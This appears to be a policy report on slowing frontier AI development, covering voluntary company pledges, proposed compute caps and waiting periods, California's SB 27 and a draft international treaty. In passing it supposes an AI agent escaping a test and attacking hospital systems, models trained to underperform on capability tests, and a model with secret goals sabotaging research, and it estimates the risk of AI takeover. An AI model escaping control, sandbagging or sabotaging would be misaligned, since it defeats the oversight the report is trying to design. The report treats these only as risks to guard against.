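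*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that the Accord needs rules for auditors too. Without them, firms that do the work properly can lose business to firms that don't. American accountants had this problem when they largely regulated themselves. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to register, inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies. AI auditors have no such supervisor. Under the Accord, they report to a committee of the AI company's board of directors, whereas Anthropic's embedded evaluators may publish what they find.

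The task force could supply some of the missing supervision. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement of the task force on October 4, the report is due on about February 1, 2027, the day after the second deadline. That would be a good time to name any company that missed that deadline.

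Ferguson warned everyone to be suspicious of companies that want an antitrust exemption, but he is now helping to supervise an accord under which competitors meet to agree on standards. With him in that role, the FTC would probably not sue over those standards, but other plaintiffs could. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of raising prices together argued that government officials had known of and approved their conduct. The Supreme Court held that this was no defence without authority from Congress. Companies that used their meetings under the Accord to agree on a slowdown would run the same risk.

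### The 2023 and 2024 commitments

The Accord follows two earlier sets of pledges, both old enough to have a track record. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. These included having independent experts test their models before release, sharing information about risks, protecting their model weights and reporting publicly on what their models could do. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

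In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani published a study of all sixteen companies, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored each company's publicly disclosed behaviour against a rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI came first with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

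A low score in this study can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without telling anyone. Companies are especially likely to stay silent about security, since details could help thieves. The figures therefore show that the public often could not tell whether companies had kept their promises, a problem the companies had mostly created themselves. The figures don't prove that companies broke about half their promises. The study recommends that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

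The second set came from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) describes three intended outcomes: companies would manage severe risks, hold themselves accountable for doing so, and be open about their methods. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

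That is a public pledge to two governments to pause under certain conditions, and it goes much further than anything in the 2026 Accord. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that sixteen companies signed at Seoul and four joined later. It counted twelve companies with published policies. Publishing a policy is about the easiest promise to keep, so twelve out of twenty is not impressive, though the twelve include most of the leading American developers.

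The promise to stop has a weaker record. The companies choose their own thresholds and can change them. Under its February 2026 policy, Anthropic no longer has to wait once it has used up its lead. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul wording, which made no exception for competition. Britain and South Korea had no power to hold the company to that wording.

Publicity has been the main sanction for breaking company pledges. In August 2025, as Time reported, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and the dispute ended there because there was no official body to rule on it.

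| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| **Outside checks** | Independent experts test models before release | Each company explains what part outsiders play, if any | An external auditor assesses the company's controls |
| **Promise to stop** | None | If a company can't keep risks below its own thresholds | None |
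| **Deadline** | None | Publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025 | December 31, 2026, and January 31, 2027 |

The Accord improves on the earlier pledges by giving auditors a continuing role and setting near-term deadlines that the White House has publicly endorsed. But it is weaker than the Seoul pledge on pausing.

### Pledges between governments

Governments have also begun to make pledges to each other. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported.

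An incident channel would be valuable even if neither country slowed down. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a test at a Chinese company and broke into American hospital computers. American officials might take this for an attack by the Chinese state. With a working channel, Chinese officials could quickly explain what had happened and help to stop it. But the channel would only help if officials answered when the other side called. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

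Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, reported by the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

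Without a text, officials can't easily carry out the agreement, and either side can later remember it differently. The two countries did better in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. That promise was narrower than the one Bessent described, but neither government can plausibly deny making it.

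Britain wants to involve more countries. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office listed its subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. There is no agreed text yet, and none of these subjects is a limit on the speed of AI development. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so the compact may delay binding rules in Britain.

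Both the United States and China signed Britain's last attempt of this kind, the Bletchley Declaration, at the first AI summit in 2023, but it contained no tangible commitments on regulation (Fortune, 2024). The American position has also been an obstacle. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, rejected global governance of AI (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Because the G20 works by consensus, the United States could block a compact or insist on a weaker one. Its talks with China suggest that it has become more willing to discuss limits since the India summit.

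The G20 has one encouraging precedent, from the last time Britain chaired it. At the London summit in April 2009, during the financial crisis, leaders set up the Financial Stability Board to monitor the financial system and coordinate reform. The following year, the G20 endorsed new international standards for how much capital banks must hold. Those standards had no legal force, but many countries wrote them into national rules. However, taxpayers had just paid for the banks' mistakes, and national regulators already had power over banks. Few governments have comparable powers over AI companies.

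### Groundwork for law, or a substitute for it

Critics can fault these pledges for having no penalties and for not requiring a pause. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the Accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work. The lack of a duty to pause is more serious for anyone who wants a slowdown. None of the 2026 pledges contains one, so the pace of AI development would stay almost the same even if every company complied perfectly, and fines for breaking the Accord wouldn't change that.

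Supporters can reply that a later binding agreement would need many of the same parts. A regulator that limited the pace of AI research would need auditors who understood how a frontier company works, and a treaty would need inspectors and a way to report incidents. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty, for example, describes a technical body that tracks chips and evaluates models, and a council that approves inspections of suspected violations. Governments can't create this expertise overnight in a crisis. Auditors who started work two years before a law passed would have that time to learn what to look for.

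Pledges have already led to law, at least in part. In October 2023, three months after the first White House commitments, Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it 15 months later, in January 2025. The Seoul commitments have fared better, since California passed a law in 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Neither measure turned the promise not to develop a model whose risks are too high into a general legal duty.

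Nuclear testing offers a more hopeful comparison. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. That November, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing without a treaty. The pause lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961. In 1963, the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, where violations were hardest to detect. The technical work that accompanied the pause had helped governments see what they could safely ban.

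The danger is that a pledge takes the place of a law. Amodei called the Accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, welcomed it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", and Basu reports that he treated the job as done. The Federation of American Scientists warns that relying on soft law indefinitely could lead to a decade of voluntary commitments without enforceable accountability.

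The case for these pledges is therefore strongest when they don't delay legislation. Hiring an auditor or opening an incident channel costs little compared with training a frontier model, and either could be very useful later. But people who want a slowdown would be making a mistake if they waited to see whether the Accord works before writing a law, because it could work exactly as intended without slowing AI development.

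## The case for national law that sets the pace

A national law can make every frontier company in a country slow down on the same day. No company has to fear that a domestic rival will carry on and overtake it, because the rival has the same duty. The government also doesn't need any company's consent. Zuckerberg's reluctance could prevent a voluntary slowdown, but a statute would bind Meta anyway. A legislature can also set penalties large enough to make slowing down each company's best choice whatever the others do. Companies would struggle to arrange such penalties among themselves.

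A national law would also remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a statute. State law can offer similar protection. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that kept raisins off the market to support their price, because the state itself had imposed the restriction. AI companies would still break the law if they used a compulsory slowdown as cover for fixing prices.

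Cigarette makers were in a similar position in 1969, when they offered to stop advertising on television and radio and asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they could stop together. Congress instead banned the advertisements from January 1971. The ban was easy to enforce because anyone with a television could spot a breach, but the companies moved much of the money into magazines and billboards. A law on the pace of AI would have to prevent companies from shifting their efforts in the same way, in work that outsiders can't see.

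### Four ways to limit the pace

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project set out four rules that the US government could impose on domestic companies. Its staff had spent less than a week on the rules and called them tentative. They suggested starting with the simplest rule and moving to better but harder ones as the government learned how to run them.

The simplest option is a temporary pause. The government would allow companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers. They could keep selling their existing models, but they couldn't train new ones or run experiments, and they would have to leave idle any chips their customers didn't need. The rule would take effect immediately, whatever models could do by then, and would need very little preparation. Companies could still stockpile machine-generated data to train on after the pause, and their researchers could keep finding ways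 to run models more efficiently. The pause would also stop safety research that needs a lot of compute, because inspectors would find it hard to tell that research apart from work on capabilities. For these reasons, the AI Futures Project sees it as a stopgap.

The next rule would set minimum shares of compute for certain uses. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also improve capabilities, by about as much as another 5% of compute would.

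Publication saves the regulator from deciding what counts as safety research. If a company used the 25% to improve its models' capabilities, it would pay the whole cost and then give the results to its competitors. However, a company might keep its best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a share of about 5%, let companies withhold some code with approval, and raise the share once the arrangement was working.

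The customer share has a different loophole. A company could sell computing time to a friendly firm, which would use it to generate training data and send the data back. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

Limiting the share of compute that companies can use for research would slow them down at once, but a fixed percentage weakens as a company buys more chips. If a company had to cut research from half of its compute to 5%, but its total compute tripled every year, it would be back to its old amount of research compute in a little over two years. The regulator would need to keep lowering the limit, and the AI Futures Project wants it to measure models' capabilities to decide when. Companies might then train their models to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could catch this by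 training the models further on the tested tasks and checking the company's research for signs of such training.

A more basic weakness is that most of the extra time from constant shares would come while models were still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have that time later, when mistakes would be more dangerous and more capable models could help with safety research.

A waiting period would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would slow companies relatively little today, when people still direct much of the research. It would slow them more if models came to do nearly all of it, because each generation would have to wait before it could help build the next. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development can therefore accept the rule without expecting it to change much.

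The delay has another benefit. A model with secret goals of its own might sabotage research or train its successor to share them. With a nine-month wait, customers and outside researchers would probably have used the model for months before it could do either.

Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. A request to speed up software, for example, could be ordinary maintenance or part of a training project. Exceptions for safety research and testing would be useful but would give companies more room to relabel their work. The AI Futures Project suggests that the regulator could drop the exceptions if they proved too easy to abuse.

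The most ambitious rule would limit risk directly. Several outside organisations would get employee-level access to each company and estimate the chance that its work over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates and require each company to stay below a ceiling. This would slow a company only when its work was dangerous. Unlike under the other rules, a company could also get credit for lowering its risk without slowing down, by choosing a less efficient but safer design, monitoring its models more closely, or withdrawing a model that had tried to deceive its developers.

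However, a ceiling on near-term risk would depend on expert judgement, and companies would press the assessors for low estimates. A government could also use inflated estimates to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a compute share that applied equally to everyone. And because the ceiling covers only near-term risk, companies would have little reason to fund safety research that might take years to produce results. The AI Futures Project thinks this rule would be the best of the four if a government ran it well, but that a bad version could displace rules that are harder to game.

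The group is confident that strict limits should begin by the time a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. In August, its staff's median estimates for that point ranged from 2027 to 2030. The staff disagreed about whether strict limits would already be worthwhile, but all wanted to start with a moderate trial, such as a safety share of 5 to 20%.

### What 1% a month adds up to

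The AI Futures Project illustrates the risk ceiling with hypothetical numbers. In its example, AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at almost every mental task. The chance that AI irreversibly takes over would be 75% if nobody slowed down. With a risk ceiling, the United States could reduce that chance to about 40% and still stay ahead of China. The group concludes that with three frontier companies, each could run an average risk of roughly 1% a month.

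It does not show its calculation, but the figure is easy to check. Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries the same independent risk *r*, the chance of getting through all of them safely is (1 − *r*)^54. A total risk of 40% means this chance is 0.6, so *r* = 1 − 0.6^(1/54), or about 0.94%. Rounding *r* up to 1% makes the total risk about 42%, which is close enough for an example.

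The 18-month figure is a bigger problem, because it assumes companies work at full speed and the ceiling is meant to slow them down. If the period stretched to 30 months, there would be 90 company-months, and a 1% risk in each would add up to about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the government would have to lower the monthly ceiling to about 0.57%. A monthly ceiling alone could therefore allow as much total risk in a long, careful slowdown as in a short, reckless race. The government would also need to cap the total or tighten the monthly figure over time.

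The calculation also assumes that the companies' risks are independent. If their methods were so similar that they would all fail or all succeed together, a 1% monthly risk over 18 months would come to only about 17%. The true figure is probably somewhere between the two estimates.

Even 0.57% would be an extraordinary risk for a government to permit. As the AI Futures Project points out, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Spread evenly over a month, 1% is about 14 in a million per hour, or roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the failure here is the permanent loss of human control. The group accepts that the number is enormous but still expects companies to have trouble meeting it, because they would be building much more capable models in quick succession.

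### Amodei's outline for legislation

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei asked for a law with five elements:

1. Companies have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators work inside the companies with continuing access.
4. A speed limit prevents AI research from becoming a fully automated loop.
5. The law controls the pace at which the most capable models advance.

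The first three would mainly help outsiders understand what companies are doing. They resemble the White House Accord and Anthropic's pledge on evaluators, but would be legally required. The last two would slow development, which distinguishes this outline from a transparency law. The outline would also let the government block risky training.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A nine-month wait would be three to four and a half times as long. To see the practical difference, suppose a company finished a much stronger model every four months.

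| | Waiting period | Best model the company could use for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's voluntary practice** | 14 days | The newest, for almost 90% of the time |
| **Amodei's outline** | 60 to 90 days | The newest, for a quarter to half of the time |
| **AI Futures Project** | 9 months | Always two or three models behind the newest |

Researchers would still spend part of every cycle working with their best model under the shorter wait, but never under the longer one. If models were improving frighteningly fast, being two or three generations behind would slow research much more than a two- or three-month pause in each cycle.

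The shorter period is easier to defend to people who worry about losing the American lead, and a legislature could lengthen it later. But if it covers only a "much stronger" model, a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in a series of small steps. The nine-month rule avoids this problem by applying to every model.

Amodei still rejects a general pause. He believes companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The AI Futures Project would use a pause to gain time while the government prepared something better. They agree on many of the policy mechanisms and disagree mainly about how forcefully to use them.

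Other companies have also begun to ask for laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, saying that industry standards "aren't enough on their own". A Microsoft white paper recommends legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research. California has now started to discuss particular percentages and numbers of days, which are harder for a company to support than limits in general.

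### California's SB 27

On December 7, 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Its sponsors are the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. The bill combines a cap on research compute with a waiting period. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes the bill's central provisions as "speed limits".

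In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) examine the bill in detail. They want it to pass and have advised the Secure AI Project on it, so their criticisms carry more weight than their praise. They think its two limits work well together, because the cap slows companies immediately and the waiting period matters more once AI does most of the research. In August, the AI Futures Project had recommended choosing either compute shares or a waiting period.

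The limits apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, counting compute and pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Such a company may use no more than a certain percentage of its compute for this research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents.

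The waiting period starts when a company last changes a frontier model's weights. Until it ends, the company may train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. The company may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs and trains frontier models. Since any change to the weights restarts the waiting period, a company that retrained a model to fix a flaw would have to wait again before using the new version for research. That might tempt it to keep researching with the flawed version.

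The regulator would be the California Office of Emergency Services, which normally coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Companies would publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute between research, serving customers and reducing risk. According to Lifland and colleagues, the reports would also cover what the models can do and how much employees think AI speeds up their work.

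The main dates are:

- April 1, 2027: the compute cap and waiting period begin
- July 2027: the regulator can limit progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety
- October 1, 2028: companies need independent verification of their reports

Legislators still have to set the bill's most important numbers, which are the percentage for the compute cap and the length of the waiting period. A cap of 60% might change nothing at a company that uses 50% of its compute for research, while a cap of 5% would be close to a pause.

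The percentage used to calculate fines is also blank. The attorney general could ask a court to order a company to comply, and could seek a fine for each violation of up to $1 million a day or that percentage of worldwide annual revenue a day, whichever is greater. At $1 million a day, a violation that lasted a year would cost $365 million, which a company that spends several billion dollars a year on research might be willing to pay. At 1% of annual revenue a day, the company would owe a full year's revenue after 100 days. The percentage legislators choose will largely determine whether companies obey the limits or treat the fines as an expense.

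SB 27 goes much further than existing law. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* SB 53 does not limit how fast companies may develop AI.

Two other bills from the same day take different approaches. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require companies to assess severe dangers before using a model internally or releasing it, and would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers. It would also let the state suspend a model in an emergency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, calls SB 11 an outright moratorium but does not analyse it. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026)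 reports that a package that day included a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, endorses SB 27. A year earlier he would not have, because he would have worried too much that the state would carry it out badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the risk is worth taking because AI could begin to improve itself within a year. This is a reasonable argument for acting before every detail is right, but it depends heavily on the forecast. Someone who expected AI to begin improving itself in 2035 would have good reason to wait for a better bill.

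### How companies could get around the bill

Lifland and colleagues' most serious complaint is that the waiting period covers only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a company could train a new model just below that threshold and use it for research immediately. The same loophole may apply to the compute cap.

The threshold is low by current standards. David Sacks puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Exempt models could still matter, though, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. Lifland and colleagues think a new model below the threshold can probably already beat the larger, older models that companies could use under a wait of several months.

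That is a bold claim, because if Sacks's figure is right, the exempt model would have to make up for a roughly hundredfold disadvantage in compute within months. General progress in training methods has rarely been that fast. But developers can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is much more efficient than starting from scratch. A small model built only for AI research could also skip most of what a general model has to learn. So the loophole may or may not be serious in April 2027, but it will get worse every year if the threshold stays the same.

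Sacks made the opposite complaint in response to Amodei's call for federal legislation, saying that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors. His objection has less force against SB 27, because companies that spend under $1 billion a year on frontier research are exempt from both limits. Legislators could therefore extend the waiting period to small models at very large companies without affecting start-ups. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

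They would need to revise the spending test at the same time. It counts only research on models above 10^25 FLOP, so a company could escape the compute cap by moving enough of its work to smaller models to fall below $1 billion.

Developers could also get around the limits by outsourcing research. A start-up could use a big developer's newest model for AI research with no waiting period, and its work wouldn't count toward the developer's compute cap. If the developer then bought the start-up or licensed its results, it would benefit from research it couldn't legally do itself. Cigarette companies made a similar move when they shifted their advertising to magazines and billboards after it was banned from television and radio. A rule against acquiring such results would help, though it would have to let developers read published research.

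Another problem is how SB 27 measures compute. The bill counts computing operations but lets each company choose its own method of counting. A company with several kinds of chip could assign them, and pick a method, so that research looked like a smaller share of the total. This would be easiest for companies with a wide mix of chips, which is unfair to the others. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a well-known pseudonymous commentator on AI, dislikes fractional compute caps but supports other parts of the bill.

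For the first 18 months, nobody independent would have to check the companies' figures, and the regulator would have no power to audit them. Lifland and colleagues consider this too weak and too slow, and they find the definition of the waiting period somewhat vague. These flaws make each other worse, because a company accused of breaking the rule could dispute its meaning while holding most of the evidence.

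Even a version without loopholes might come too late. One of the five authors has a median estimate of May 2027 for an AI that surpasses human AI researchers, and the others have medians later that year. The group expects unusually fast progress, so it fears that even an April start, which would be very fast for a legislature, could be too late. With optimistic assumptions, Lifland and colleagues think the bill might gain about a year. They would want governments to use that year to arrange a longer slowdown, nationally or with other countries.

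### The bill's prospects

SB 27 is still only a proposal. The California legislature starts the main part of its session on January 4, 2027 (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). The April deadline is very ambitious because a California bill that passes in an ordinary session normally takes effect the following January. To start in April, SB 27 would have to pass as an urgency measure, which requires the votes of two-thirds of the members in each house.

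The governor could also veto it. In 2024, Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier AI safety, after objections from much of the industry. He signed SB 53 a year later. His successor takes office in January 2027 and would decide on SB 27. Mowshowitz says the new bills follow the recommendations of a recent report from Newsom's administration and in places go beyond them. He also names employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who support one or both bills, though their employers may not.

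A state would be regulating an industry that operates nationwide. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters in California, but SpaceX has its headquarters in Texas, and all of them can rent or build data centres elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in cramped conditions, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of those pigs. The ruling helps California's case, but the pork law covered a product sold in the state, while SB 27 covers research that a company might do entirely outside it. A company challenging the bill would probably start with that difference.

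### Congress and the states

Federal law would avoid that problem, but Congress has not come close to setting a pace. In September 2026, opponents blocked a Senate bill that would have given the government access to new models 45 days before release, compared with a maximum of 30 days under Trump's June executive order. Like the reviews under that order, an access period alone delays releases but not a company's internal research.

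Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on July 23. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk among the bill's requirements, which would be stricter for larger developers. None of these requirements directly limits how fast AI is developed. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

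The FRONTIER Act is meant to replace a patchwork of state rules with national standards. California, New York and Illinois have already passed frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Under the US constitutional doctrine of *pre-emption*, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all.

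A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would, for three years after it passed, pre-empt state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek reports that it has bipartisan support but that nobody has formally introduced it. The compute cap and waiting period in SB 27 are clear examples of what the draft would forbid. If Congress passed it in spring 2027, states could not set a pace until spring 2030. That period would cover nearly the whole range of dates by which the AI Futures Project expected AI to automate coding.

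Supporters of pre-emption have good arguments. If several states set different compute caps and counted compute in different ways, a company would have to satisfy all of them. The strictest state would in effect decide for the whole country, even though voters in Texas, for example, have no say in who governs California. Only the federal government can offer another country a matching slowdown, or relax the limits when intelligence agencies learn that a rival is catching up.

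These arguments support a federal limit on the pace of AI development, but neither of the two proposals is known to include one. Pre-empting state laws without setting such a limit would leave nobody in the United States legally required to slow down. White says Congress seems unable to agree on how to balance safety and innovation, and the states are acting partly for that reason. Congress has also been wary of blocking state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.

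Congress could instead pre-empt state limits only once a federal limit at least as strict is in force. Or it could copy the Clean Air Act, which generally stops states from setting their own emission standards for new cars but allows California to apply for a waiver. Other states can then adopt California's standards. For decades this let one state move first while manufacturers faced at most two sets of rules. The arrangement still depended on continued federal approval, and in June 2025 Trump signed resolutions revoking three of California's waivers.

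## The case for a binding treaty between states

A national law can't slow down a company in another country. If the United States stopped all its frontier developers, Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China did so, a developer in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Advocates of a treaty conclude that a long pause has to cover every country that could train a frontier model, beginning with the United States and China.

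Countries face a similar dilemma to the two companies in the earlier example, where racing alone was worth 4 and slowing together only 3. Here too, inspections and penalties can make racing less attractive. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks winning the race is also worth less than it seems. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he points out that nuclear weapons are very unlikely to harm the country that owns them, whereas an AI that nobody can control threatens the winner too. If that risk cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 1, each country would do best by slowing down as long as it trusted the other to do the same, and inspections could provide that trust. But a leader who expects the winner to stay in control would still value racing alone at 4.

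Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a treaty, since governments already take strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives on average. They admit that a treaty would have serious drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and investors would lose money.

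Many experts would dispute the 10%. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower. The argument would still hold at a much lower figure, because removing even a 1% risk would be worth a great deal. It depends more on whether a treaty would reduce the risk.

### The draft treaty, article by article

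In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Many of its 15 articles are based on older arms control treaties. Scher and colleagues describe the draft's numbers as best guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

Under Article I, each country promises not to develop superintelligence or allow work that materially advances toward it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised work beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. Inspectors would only have to show that a training run was too large, not what its developers intended.

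Article III sets up the treaty body. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, makes the main decisions, and both have to agree. A Coalition Technical Body under the council does the daily work. Its director-general can change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Other countries can join the treaty, and the council can invite them to its debates, but they can't vote unless the council admits them as members. Those are demanding terms for countries like India or France, but nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets only five of them keep nuclear weapons.

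Taiwan is another difficulty, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. The authors point out that Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but still accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest doing the same for chips.

Article IV limits training by the amount of compute:

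- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a new model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.
- For models that existed before the treaty, further training may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.

The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but each country could still veto ordinary commercial models in the other. The ceiling was already slightly below the frontier in August 2025, when the paper compared it with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If Sacks is right that leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP, the ceiling is a thousandth of that. People could keep using existing models, but companies couldn't train new ones on a similar scale.

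Article V gives each country 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared facility. Each country also has to give the technical body a register of the chips, update it every 90 days, and report transfers two weeks in advance. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The authors chose 16 because that many H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. They admit that the smallest clusters would be hard to find.

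Articles VI and VII cover AI chips from production to their use in data centres. Countries in the treaty could buy AI chips from each other, but outsiders normally couldn't buy them, which gives outsiders a good reason to join. The council could cap yearly chip production to prevent any country from stockpiling chips and then quickly breaking away. Inspectors would continuously monitor how declared chips were used. If they couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off.

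Articles VIII and IX restrict research, which the authors accept is normally a bad idea. The articles would ban work on more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, on training methods that evade monitoring, and on better AI chips. Countries would have to prevent people from publishing, funding or even teaching prohibited research. To detect it, inspectors could interview researchers, track their job changes and work inside high-risk organisations. The authors estimate that the top AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, so monitoring them may be feasible. The restrictions might not be constitutional in the United States. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether blocking publication of such information violates freedom of speech.

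Article X protects whistleblowers, offers them asylum and allows *challenge inspections* of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours. However, every member of the Executive Council must consent to each challenge inspection, so China or the United States could block one on its own territory. Routine monitoring of declared sites would continue, but a state that cheated would hide its work elsewhere. The article is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a stricter rule. Under that treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it, and the suspected state can't vote. A revised draft should copy that rule.

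Articles XI and XII set out enforcement in stages. A country that receives a complaint must reply within five days. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party may sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities of a country that is trying to build superintelligence, and the other parties agree not to treat this as aggression. The acting country must explain its actions publicly and stop once the danger has passed.

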